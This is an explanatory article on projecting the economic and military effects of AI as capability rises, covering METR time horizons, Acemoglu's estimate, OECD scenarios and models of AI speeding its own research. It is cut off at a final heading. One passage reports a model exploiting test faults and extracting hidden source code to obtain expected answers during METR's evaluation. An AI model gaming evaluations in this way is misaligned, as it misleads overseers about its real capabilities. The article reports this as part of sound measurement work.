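# Scenario analysis with rising AI capability: projecting military and economic consequences as systems improve

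## What it means to let AI capability grow within a scenario

Scenario analysis with rising AI capability is a way of studying how artificial intelligence could change economies and armed forces while the technology is still improving. The analyst assumes that AI systems get better during the years under study, and recalculates output, employment, military strength and how rival states behave as the systems improve. AI 2027, a narrative of rapid progress published in 2025, is a well-known example, and the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, has published economic scenarios. Most studies of AI's effects instead start from the systems of one date, measure how much those systems help with particular kinds of work, and estimate the effects once many people use them.

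A scenario is an internally consistent account of how events could unfold under stated assumptions, with or without a probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it always has a stated or implied probability. People often use forecasts as if they were scenarios, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing so. The paper reviews work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models largely drafted the review, which was produced for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. It points out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. The advice is sensible, but a planner with a fixed budget still needs a rough sense of likelihood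 to decide how much to spend on each scenario.

Scenario analysis grew out of nuclear strategy. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the magazine strategy+business. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn advised writers to start from a reasonable version of the present but not to limit themselves to the most probable events, since real history is often implausible even in retrospect. The oil company Shell brought the method into business. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives, dates Shell's start to 1967, when its planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. Shell left the exercise with two scenarios, one of continued growth and one in which politics restricts the oil supply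 and governments take control of the industry. Wack later claimed that Shell's 1972 scenarios had let the company foresee the oil price shock of 1973–74. *Ghost in a Shell* treats that claim as the start of a myth, and presents the scenarios as tools for influencing managers and governments as well as for thinking ahead. The same suspicion is fair with AI scenarios, because some of the firms that build AI systems also make the boldest public predictions about them.

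### Capability, deployment and the path between dates

Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, while deployment is the extent to which people put available AI to productive or military use. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because one is talking about capability and the other about its consequences. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the full automation of labour the same chance until 2116. Some of that gap reflects the extra step of deployment, and some probably reflects the wording of the questions, which strongly affects answers in such surveys.

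A capability path is the assumed level of AI capability at each date in a scenario. The simplest way to get one is to extend a measured trend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Between 2019 and 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months. If H₀ is the horizon at the start and d the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is

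H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

If the doubling time d is seven months, a one-hour horizon grows to sixteen hours after 28 months. This growth is exogenous, meaning the analyst sets it in advance. A recession, export ban or war within the scenario does not change the growth path unless the analyst revises it manually.

Growth is endogenous when the model itself produces it from investment, research and use. Tom Davidson built an influential model of this kind in 2023, in which AI systems take over part of the research that improves AI. In the formula, d is then no longer constant. It shortens if AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder, and lengthens if the problems get harder faster. This lets an analyst examine how a policy would affect capability itself, which is impossible with an exogenous path. However, the model needs inputs that nobody has measured well. Sarma and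 colleagues note that the rate at which AI can automate research tasks, and the ceiling on that automation, dominate the output of Davidson's model, and that no one has systematically replicated or stress-tested it.

### An estimate with capability held still

*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) recounts Wack's complaint that forecasts fail when people need them most, because forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today. The same complaint can be made about a fixed-capability analysis, which holds AI systems at a single level throughout the period it covers. The best-known example of such an analysis shows both this weakness and the strengths of the approach.

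In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimates how much AI will add to productivity over ten years. He treats the economy as a collection of tasks and uses a version of Hulten's theorem. For small changes, the gain in total productivity equals the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu's share is about 4.6%. He reaches it by taking an estimate that AI could affect roughly 20% of tasks, and a second estimate that firms would find automation worthwhile for about 23% of those within ten years. His cost saving is about 14.4%. Experiments with AI tools suggested savings of around 27% in labour costs, and labour accounts for a little over half of the total cost. The product is

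0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) about 0.66% higher after a decade. That is less than 0.07% a year. Time does pass in this estimate, but only adoption moves. The tools that firms are adopting in year ten save as much per task as the tools in the experiments.

Some analysts hold AI capability fixed because people have measured the effects of existing systems and cannot measure those of future ones. A critic of Acemoglu's estimate can look for a better study of each of his inputs. Acemoglu himself argues that the early experiments may overstate AI's benefits, because they covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his figure to about 0.53%. An analyst who lets capability grow can check much less of the projection against measurements. Among the signals available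 to planners, Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as highly robust and projections of economic impact as low in robustness.

If the affected share rises from 4.6% to 20% as systems improve, the same calculation gives 0.20 × 0.144, or about 2.9%, more than four times the original figure. In Acemoglu's terms, this is roughly what happens if firms find it worthwhile to automate every task that AI can already affect, and AI does not become able to affect any new ones. Even a share of 100% would give only 14.4%, so spreading today's savings across more tasks cannot produce the dramatic growth that some scenarios describe. That growth would also require larger savings on each task, and the multiplication no longer works when those savings grow.

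Hulten's theorem values each saving at the task's present share of spending. A large saving changes that share. Which way it goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one task can replace another in production. Below 1, tasks are hard to swap, spending shifts towards whatever remains expensive, and the scarce tasks hold back output. Above 1, firms pile into the cheap tasks. If s is the share of affected tasks, x the cost saving and σ the elasticity, the standard formula for productivity relative to its starting level is

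[(1 − s) + s(1 − x)^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ)),

and at σ = 1 it becomes (1 − x)^(−s). The table applies it to a 20% share, with the prices of labour and capital held constant. The figures are plain arithmetic and not results of Acemoglu's.

| Method | Gain with a 14.4% saving | Gain with a 90% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Simple multiplication | 2.9% | 18% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 3.1% | 34% |
| Elasticity 1 | 3.2% | 58% |
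| Elasticity 2 | 3.4% | 180% |

For savings of the size that experimenters have found, the choice of method hardly matters, so Acemoglu's shortcut works well. For savings of 90%, the estimated gain ranges from 34% to 180% depending on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because the affected tasks shrink from 20% of spending to about 7% at an elasticity of 0.5 and grow to about 71% at an elasticity of 2. The formula also leaves out new products, new investment and any effect of AI on the pace of research, all of which matter more as capability rises.

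### The chain from capability to consequence

A better AI system does not make a country richer or stronger by existing. The effects run through a chain:

capability → use → economic and military effect → reaction of rivals → capability.

The step each arrow represents takes time, and these delays change the results. Suppose again that the share of tasks worth automating climbs steadily from 4.6% to 20% over ten years, but that firms need three years to put each new capability to work. In year ten they are using what became possible in year seven, when the share was about 15.4%, so the productivity gain is 2.2% instead of 2.9%. A three-year delay matters little when capability grows slowly, but when it grows fast, the delay creates a wide gap between what AI can do in the laboratory and what appears in economic statistics.

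A gain in AI capability can have military effects sooner than economic ones. National output responds only when many firms have changed how they work, but a cyberattack or a new weapon may need only one capable user. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that dangerous capabilities can matter well before wide deployment. A scenario that assumes the same delay between capability and effect for both will tend to place the military consequences too late.

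The effects of rising AI capability can also drive further progress in several ways. AI systems can do part of the work of AI research. Sales of AI services pay for more computing equipment. A government that fears falling behind may add public money or relax its rules. Many scenario writers leave out some of these connections to keep the exercise manageable. For its scenario set *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed 25 factors and kept nine, treating each as something that either happens or does not. This gave 512 combinations, from which the team discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or less relevant. The team left rapid uptake, job loss and decisive strategic advantage (here, the ability of AI systems to undermine nuclear deterrence) out of the nine because it judged that they mostly follow from capability and the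 other factors.

That is a reasonable way to avoid double counting, but it removes the feedback loop. If unemployment is only an output of the scenario, it cannot slow the growth of AI. Yet the Centre's own list of forces that could stop that growth includes public backlash, and large job losses are an obvious cause of backlash.

### What growth makes harder

Letting capability grow adds three difficulties: the systems change before anyone has measured their effects, effects can jump when capability crosses a threshold, and people act on expected as well as existing capability.

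Measuring an economic effect usually takes longer than building the next model. Four leading developers each released a major new system between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and the International AI Safety Report, an annual assessment first published in January 2025, needed two interim updates before the end of that year. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold during a two-year study. In a careful randomised trial by METR, experienced software developers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed that the tools had sped them up by 20%. The result is a strong warning against trusting impressions, but the trial tested tools from early 2025. It is extrapolation to assume either that the 19% slowdown persists with later systems or that it has vanished. Repeating the experiment at several levels of capability would be more useful for a scenario in which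 AI improves, because the analyst needs to know how the effect changes and has only isolated points.

Even if capability rises smoothly, thresholds can make its effects sudden. Consider a job of twenty steps in which one mistake spoils the result. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. Accuracy on single steps has risen by less than five percentage points, but an employer would see the tool go from useless to dependable. Some researchers have argued that apparent leaps in AI ability come from pass-or-fail scoring and disappear on a continuous scale. That may well be true of the systems, but employers and generals often apply pass-or-fail standards too. The Centre for Future Generations builds a threshold into its scenarios by counting AI research as automated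 once AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster. This makes the scenarios easy to tell apart, but less useful for understanding a world in which agents only double the speed of research.

Expected gains in AI capability can have consequences before they arrive. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, largely on equipment for AI, and much of that spending makes sense only if later systems are far more capable than the ones on sale. Forecasts can also help bring about the progress they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare them to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a target that the whole industry planned around. Governments can act early too, and the Centre's method looks weakest in how it handles this. The Centre rules out any scenario in which the United States and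 China escalate their rivalry over AI without automated AI research, because it doubts that AI would become a security priority without the rapid gains such research brings. But it defines escalation as both governments launching projects worth more than $10 billion to outpace each other, and a government that expects automated research in three years has reason to start spending now.

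## Projecting the capability path from measurements and described levels

An analyst who sets the capability path in advance can extend a measured trend or describe in words what AI systems can do at a future date. Extending a trend gives a number for every month, but only for the kind of work that someone has measured. A description can cover everything from conversation to robotics, though people may disagree about whether AI systems have reached the level it describes.

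### Extending the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a skilled person. People often mistake it for the length of time a system can run unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a skilled person would.

To get the human times, METR pays contractors to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The contractors work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires, because they start each task without background. Someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker. Where METR has no reliable human time,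 it uses an estimate. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

The next step is to fit a curve to those results. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) sets out the formula, which amounts to this: if a task takes a person L hours, the system's chance of success is

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^β).

METR chooses H and β to match the observed passes and fails as closely as possible. When L equals H, the chance of success is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, and at 80% it is H × (1/4)^(1/β).

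Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR added to its results in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. With a starting value H₀ of 12 hours, the growth formula H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d) gives these horizons for February 2028. The last column uses METR's working month of 167 hours.

| Doubling time d | Data behind it | Horizon after two years | In full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
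| 196 days | Models from 2019 to 2025 | about 160 hours | 1 month |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | about 570 hours | 3½ months |
| 4 months | Possible speed-up during 2024 | about 770 hours | 4½ months |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | about 3,500 hours | 21 months |

All four doubling times come from METR. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions the four-month figure as a possible acceleration. The other three date from January 2026, when METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the 196-day trend combines old and new estimates.

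The choice of doubling time therefore determines whether AI is projected to handle a programming project that takes a month or one that takes nearly two years, and METR's data do not settle which doubling time is right. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days around its 131-day figure, and that range alone puts the 2028 horizon anywhere from about 280 to about 1,360 hours. The 89-day figure is based on the shortest period and is sensitive to the choice of tasks. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give about 1,250 hours in 2028 instead of 3,500. The 131-day rate looks like the most sensible central case because it excludes the very weak early systems but still uses more than two years of data. A scenario should still show what happens at the faster and slower rates.

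Mistakes in the starting value matter less than mistakes in the growth rate. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical error that had inflated its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to a quarter. With a doubling time of 131 days, horizons grow by that much in about six weeks. The original paper's trend reached a horizon of 167 hours in 2030. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, even the slower doubling time of 196 days leads to 167 hours in early 2028.

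Few other measures allow the same calculation. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so it is not an independent check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also has its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which is more useful. The index combines scores from many tests into one number, and the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Extending that trend in a straight line gives a gain of 28 to 30 points in two years. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, each doubling corresponds to roughly five points on the index, so a straight line on one measure can describe the same progress as an exponential curve on the other. The index covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks do, but its points have no unit, so a 30-point gain is harder for an employer to picture than a 160-hour task.

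### Describing levels in words

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), gives a fuller picture of what AI might be able to do. In its four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper gives no probabilities, though the experts consulted for it mostly expected something between slowing and continuing.

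The scenarios use nine existing OECD capability indicators. Six cover mental and social abilities: language, problem solving, creativity, social skill, learning and memory, and the ability to judge one's own reasoning. The other three cover vision, handling objects, and how well a robot can act on its own in everyday surroundings. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human level. The OECD rated the best systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on all nine. Each scenario also relies on an extrapolation of time horizons, with a different rule for the doubling time.

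| Scenario for mid-2030 | Rule for the time horizon | Software task at 50% success | Language | Problem solving | Physical manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays constant | 24 days | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | over a month | 5 | 5 | 4 |

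The descriptions also cover how much help the systems need from people, which horizons don't measure. If progress slows, people still have to define each task clearly and review the important decisions. If it continues, people set general directions and limits, and AI systems do the rest of a digital project themselves. If it accelerates, the systems pursue broad strategic goals and revise them when circumstances change. These differences matter a great deal for employment. Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants in which abilities grow unevenly, such as "Digital-Only AI", where systems do office work well but make little progress with physical tasks.

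The numbers behind the descriptions are weaker. In the accelerating scenario, suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The time needed for every future doubling is then

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10d.

If d is seven months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than six years. METR (2026) gives an argument for growth of this general kind in a January note on the limits of the time horizon. An AI system that could do everything people do would have no maximum task length, so the horizon should eventually grow faster than exponentially. But the argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and Hobbs and colleagues admit that their 10% is fairly arbitrary. They calculate that the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, and in 2034 if each were 3% faster. In the same note, METR reports that the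 AI Futures group's timelines model is similarly sensitive, and that changing the equivalent assumption can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The OECD figures also count a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, as if people worked day and night. Hobbs and colleagues' figure of 24 days for software matches eight doublings from a 2025 level of 137 minutes, which gives about 585 hours. At METR's 167 hours a month, that is three and a half months of full-time work. The summary of the continuing scenario describes tasks that take a person roughly a month, so it understates the paper's own extrapolation for software. Anyone using these figures in an economic model should convert them to hours first.

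One of the four software figures was already out of date when the OECD published the paper. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and assumed that software horizons would level off at about four hours if progress stalled. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, a model released in the month of publication, was three times as high. Progress could still stall, but it would now do so at a higher level.

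The International AI Safety Report adopted the same broad range of futures. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that they drew on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. According to their executive summary, progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. It suggests that shortages of data or energy could slow progress and that AI's help with AI research could accelerate it. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge help from Bengio, Clare and other contributors to the Safety Report, so the agreement between the two documents is weak evidence that the range is right.

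The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook for European decision-makers, gave AI in August 2026 a 5% chance of plateauing over the next 36 months, a 50% chance of continuing at its recent pace, and a 45% chance of accelerating. The three projections differ only in the assumed speed of technical progress. They treat policy, adoption and public reaction as consequences of that progress, so a backlash against job losses cannot slow AI down. The probabilities help to sort possible policies. The institute recommends some measures whatever happens, such as helping small firms adopt AI, and reserves others for the accelerated projection, such as emergency plans for workers who lose their jobs.

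The institute's 45% probability is a forecast, although it calls its framework "not a prediction, but preparation", and the forecast would be hard to score because no measurable boundary separates the projections. The continued pace is "steady but not explosive", while the accelerated pace has compounding gains and possible sudden jumps. If the time horizon doubled every 89 days until 2029, one reader could call that steady and another explosive. A measurable boundary, such as a doubling time below 100 days for a full year, would make the probabilities much more useful. The projections also leave no obvious place for the OECD's second scenario, in which AI keeps improving but more slowly than before, although several experts thought something like it likely. To illustrate expert opinion on the accelerated projection, the page uses the timelines of three current heads of AI companies and one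 former head of Google, who are hardly neutral. The UK government's scenarios for 2030 also describe capability largely in words, and measurable boundaries would help there too.

### Beyond the longest test

A measurable boundary is only as reliable as the measurement, and METR's tests are running out of difficult tasks. The enlarged set contains 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and none that takes over 30 hours. The 3,500-hour horizon in the earlier example is more than a hundred times longer than any task METR has tried. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks, and in a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading AI tests often saturate within two years of release, and recommend watching several imperfect indicators together.

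The human times for long tasks are uncertain too. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. When it compared estimates with measured times on other tasks, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. The longest estimates are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR's rough correction would lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of 60%, or none at all.

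The fitted curve can give odd results near the longest tasks in the test. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which extends it further into task lengths that METR has barely tested. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%, while their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

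A handful of tasks can also change the apparent speed of progress. METR has published about 15% of its tasks. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few published AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks. METR's January estimate for GPT-5, an OpenAI model released six months before Opus 4.6, was 214 minutes. Compared with that estimate, 12 hours implies a doubling time of about three and a half months, and 7 hours and 11 minutes implies about six months. The comparison is rough, because excluding the published tasks would also shift GPT-5's horizon a little, but it shows that a single new result is weak evidence about whether progress has sped up.

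Cheating caused a more serious problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the attempts that involved cheating as failures, as it normally does, 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

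Projections from GPT-5.6 Sol can start at 11.3 or 270 hours, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that choice shifts the projected date for any given capability level by about 20 months. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly because of the long-term trend. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but because it relies partly on the trend, the result is not independent evidence that the trend has continued.

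### From hours of software work to value

Even if METR solved all these problems and measured a horizon of exactly 12 hours, an employer could not hand over every task shorter than that. A 50% horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time on average, and its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours in METR's original tests. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Such a system is already valuable if the employer can tell in advance which tasks belong in the first group, but otherwise someone has to check all of its work.

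Requiring higher reliability sharply shortens the horizon. With β at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes, roughly in line with METR's results for Opus 4.6. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, and on the same curve the 98% horizon is about one minute. That figure is calculated, not measured. METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 131 days, it will reach 12 hours, today's 50% horizon, in about 14 months. When Bengio and colleagues described what AI agents can do reliably, they cited programming tasks of about half an hour, which is close to GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes and far below its 50% horizon.

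Progress also differs between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when AI systems operated a computer by looking at the screen. According to figures Hobbs and colleagues take from METR's 2025 comparison, the systems could handle 1.8 minutes of such computer use, and this horizon doubled every four months. Tesla's self-driving software managed 93 minutes, but its horizon doubled every 20 months. If both trends held, computer use would overtake driving after about two and a half years. METR cautions that many of these data are less solid than its software data, so the crossing date is unreliable. Still, a scenario that uses the same capability path for programming, office work and driving will get the order of events wrong.

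Even within software, longer tasks are not reliably worth more. METR's note on limitations describes a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, in which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. METR's researcher does not know why. One would expect better-paid jobs to take longer and be harder. If models do not fail at them more often, then the hours a job takes are a poor guide to what it pays.

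The effect on working time is just as uncertain. To work out how much faster a team becomes, an analyst has to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and fixing mistakes. METR suggests collecting this data from screen recordings or the logs of programming tools. If the horizon doubled, people might have to step in half as often, but each problem might be more complicated and take longer to fix. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They also involve no colleagues, whereas most projects that last for months depend on other people.

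Military value is even harder to infer from these numbers. Because METR's tests include cybersecurity tasks, a longer horizon suggests that AI could handle more of the technical work in a cyberattack. It is much weaker evidence of what AI could do in supply, reconnaissance or combat, where vision and movement matter and the enemy is trying to make the system fail. An analyst can assume that a 570-hour horizon doubles a cyber unit's output, but METR's trend doesn't support that assumption, so it needs separate evidence.

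## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Extending a trend line means assuming that AI will keep improving at its old pace even after AI systems take over much of AI research. In an endogenous path, better AI does more of the research that produces the next systems. Many people call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out in a July note that some writers use the phrase for any feedback and others only for AI that improves itself without people.

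### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Software efficiency, S, measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. If S doubles, they can train an equally good system with half the computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for innovation in general in 1995. In a simple form, with R for research effort, it is

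growth rate of S = R / S^k.

The exponent k sets how quickly research gets harder. At k = 0.5, a fourfold rise in S halves the growth that the same effort produces. Now suppose that better software also adds to research effort, so that R = c × S^m, where c is a constant and m is the strength of AI's help. Then

growth rate of S = c × S^(m − k).

If nobody adds more people or chips, each doubling of S takes 2^(k − m) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates when m is larger than k and slows when m is smaller. The table shows the doubling times for k = 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months.

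| AI's help m | Second doubling | Time until S is 32 times higher | Time until S is 1,024 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.7 months | 3.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.2 | 14.8 months | 7.9 years | 30 years |

At m = 0.8, all future doublings together take 64 months, so the formula gives infinite efficiency at the end of that period. The formula leaves out physical limits, which would end the process earlier.

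A loop that would fade by itself can still make progress much faster while companies keep adding researchers and computers. If this outside effort grows at a rate n, the growth rate of S settles at n / (k − m). With k = 0.5, S grows at a rate of 2n without AI's help and 3.3n with m = 0.2, an increase of two thirds. The loop multiplies the growth rate by 1 / (1 − m/k), so m/k is a convenient measure of the loop's strength. Acceleration sustains itself only when m/k is above 1.

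### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model put this loop into a full projection. One main input is the computing power needed to train AGI, which Davidson based on comparisons with the human brain. Another is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so it rises when developers buy more chips or find better methods.

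The simulation divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. Effective compute at each date determines what share of them AI can do. That share, together with the computing power available for experiments and for running AI workers, determines total research effort. The simulation uses a Jones-type equation to calculate how much this effort improves the software, then recalculates effective compute and repeats the process.

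Suppose going from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and closes the gap in three and a half years. If AI's help doubles the growth rate of software, efficiency grows ninefold a year and the gap closes in two and a half years. Even this large boost to software research saves only a year, because training compute already accounted for more than half of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale.

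With Davidson's original settings, the model projected AGI around 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The brain comparison and the size of the gap remain guesses. Epoch AI's later GATE model uses the same basic method and also models the wider economy.

### The AI Futures Model

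The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released its own model in December 2025. The model has 33 parameters and uses METR's time horizon instead of the brain comparison. The group runs it many times with different parameter values, in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do, along an S-shaped curve. The model then adds up human and AI coding work, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only about a third, so the tasks that AI does badly hold back the rest. Extra workers also bring diminishing returns, and a hundredfold increase in coding labour counts as only a tenfold increase in coding speed. The next equations combine coding labour L with the computing power C available for experiments:

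experiments completed = [w × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − w) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

research effort = research judgement × experiments completed

growth rate of S = research effort / S^k.

Here w is the weight on computing power, and ρ is about −0.155, so computing power and coders are somewhat hard to substitute for each other. Research judgement, called taste in the model, is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher.

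Three milestones divide the results into stages. The first is the automated coder, an AI system that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human programmers. After that, coding is cheap and people contribute mainly research judgement, until the second milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, makes human researchers unnecessary. The last stage ends with the third milestone, superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at virtually every mental task.

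In the last stage, the outcome depends heavily on whether better judgement can sustain acceleration by itself. At the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, k is 0.315 and m is 0.248, which gives a loop strength of 0.79. At that strength, each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of his simulations, the loop strength is above 1 and the doublings get shorter. In the rest, growth in computing power matters. The median simulation still goes from automated coder to superintelligence in about five years.

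The same team's older model, built for AI 2027, put a slightly stronger version of the automated coder in January 2027 at its median settings. The new model put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model did not account for software gains becoming harder to find, and it had a bug in how it estimated AI's early contribution. The team says that changes to the model moved their views more than new evidence did, which is a good reason to distrust precise dates from any such model.

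### How far the automated coder moves

To estimate when the automated coder will arrive, the December model requires an assumption about the time horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers, which nobody knows. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also helped build the model, first assumed three years of human work at 80% reliability and later lowered that to one year. The next table starts from an 80% horizon of 71 minutes in February 2026, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, and a first doubling time of four months. Its dates are simple arithmetic and leave out AI's effect on research.

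| Horizon needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | May 2028 | September 2029 | January 2032 |
| 3 years | July 2028 | March 2030 | July 2033 |
| 100 years | late 2028 | late 2031 | early 2040 |

The horizon required for an automated coder makes little difference if each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. Raising the requirement from one year to a hundred then delays the automated coder by about six months. The delay is over two years if every doubling takes the same time, and eight years if each takes longer than the last.

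The full model is similarly sensitive to this assumption, and changing it let METR move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2050. With Kokotajlo's December settings, assuming that doublings do not get easier delayed the arrival from 2029 to 2034. A constant doubling time of four months brought it back to 2030. Any scenario that relies on the early dates should therefore also show the result when doublings do not get easier.

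The builders have since brought their forecasts forward. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because METR's new task set showed faster growth and newly tested models kept up with it, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon to one year, a judgement he made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

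In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to date the automated coder without a time horizon. One extrapolates AI company revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U₀ is uplift today, U₁ the uplift of an automated coder and d the doubling time, the wait is

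d × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a requirement of 20x for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Together they put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32x, the figure from the full model, adds less than four months. This is an improvement on the time horizon, where the requirement is open to debate by a factor of 100. The main weakness is now the estimate of today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the low end of one METR study, as something like a lower bound, and starting there would delay the date to spring 2030.

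The AI Futures Project finds it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all lead to similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views. The August version also includes the time needed to retrain a system before it benefits from new methods, which somewhat slows the later stages. Its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner who expects pauses or new regulation has to add the delay separately.

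### METR's simpler model

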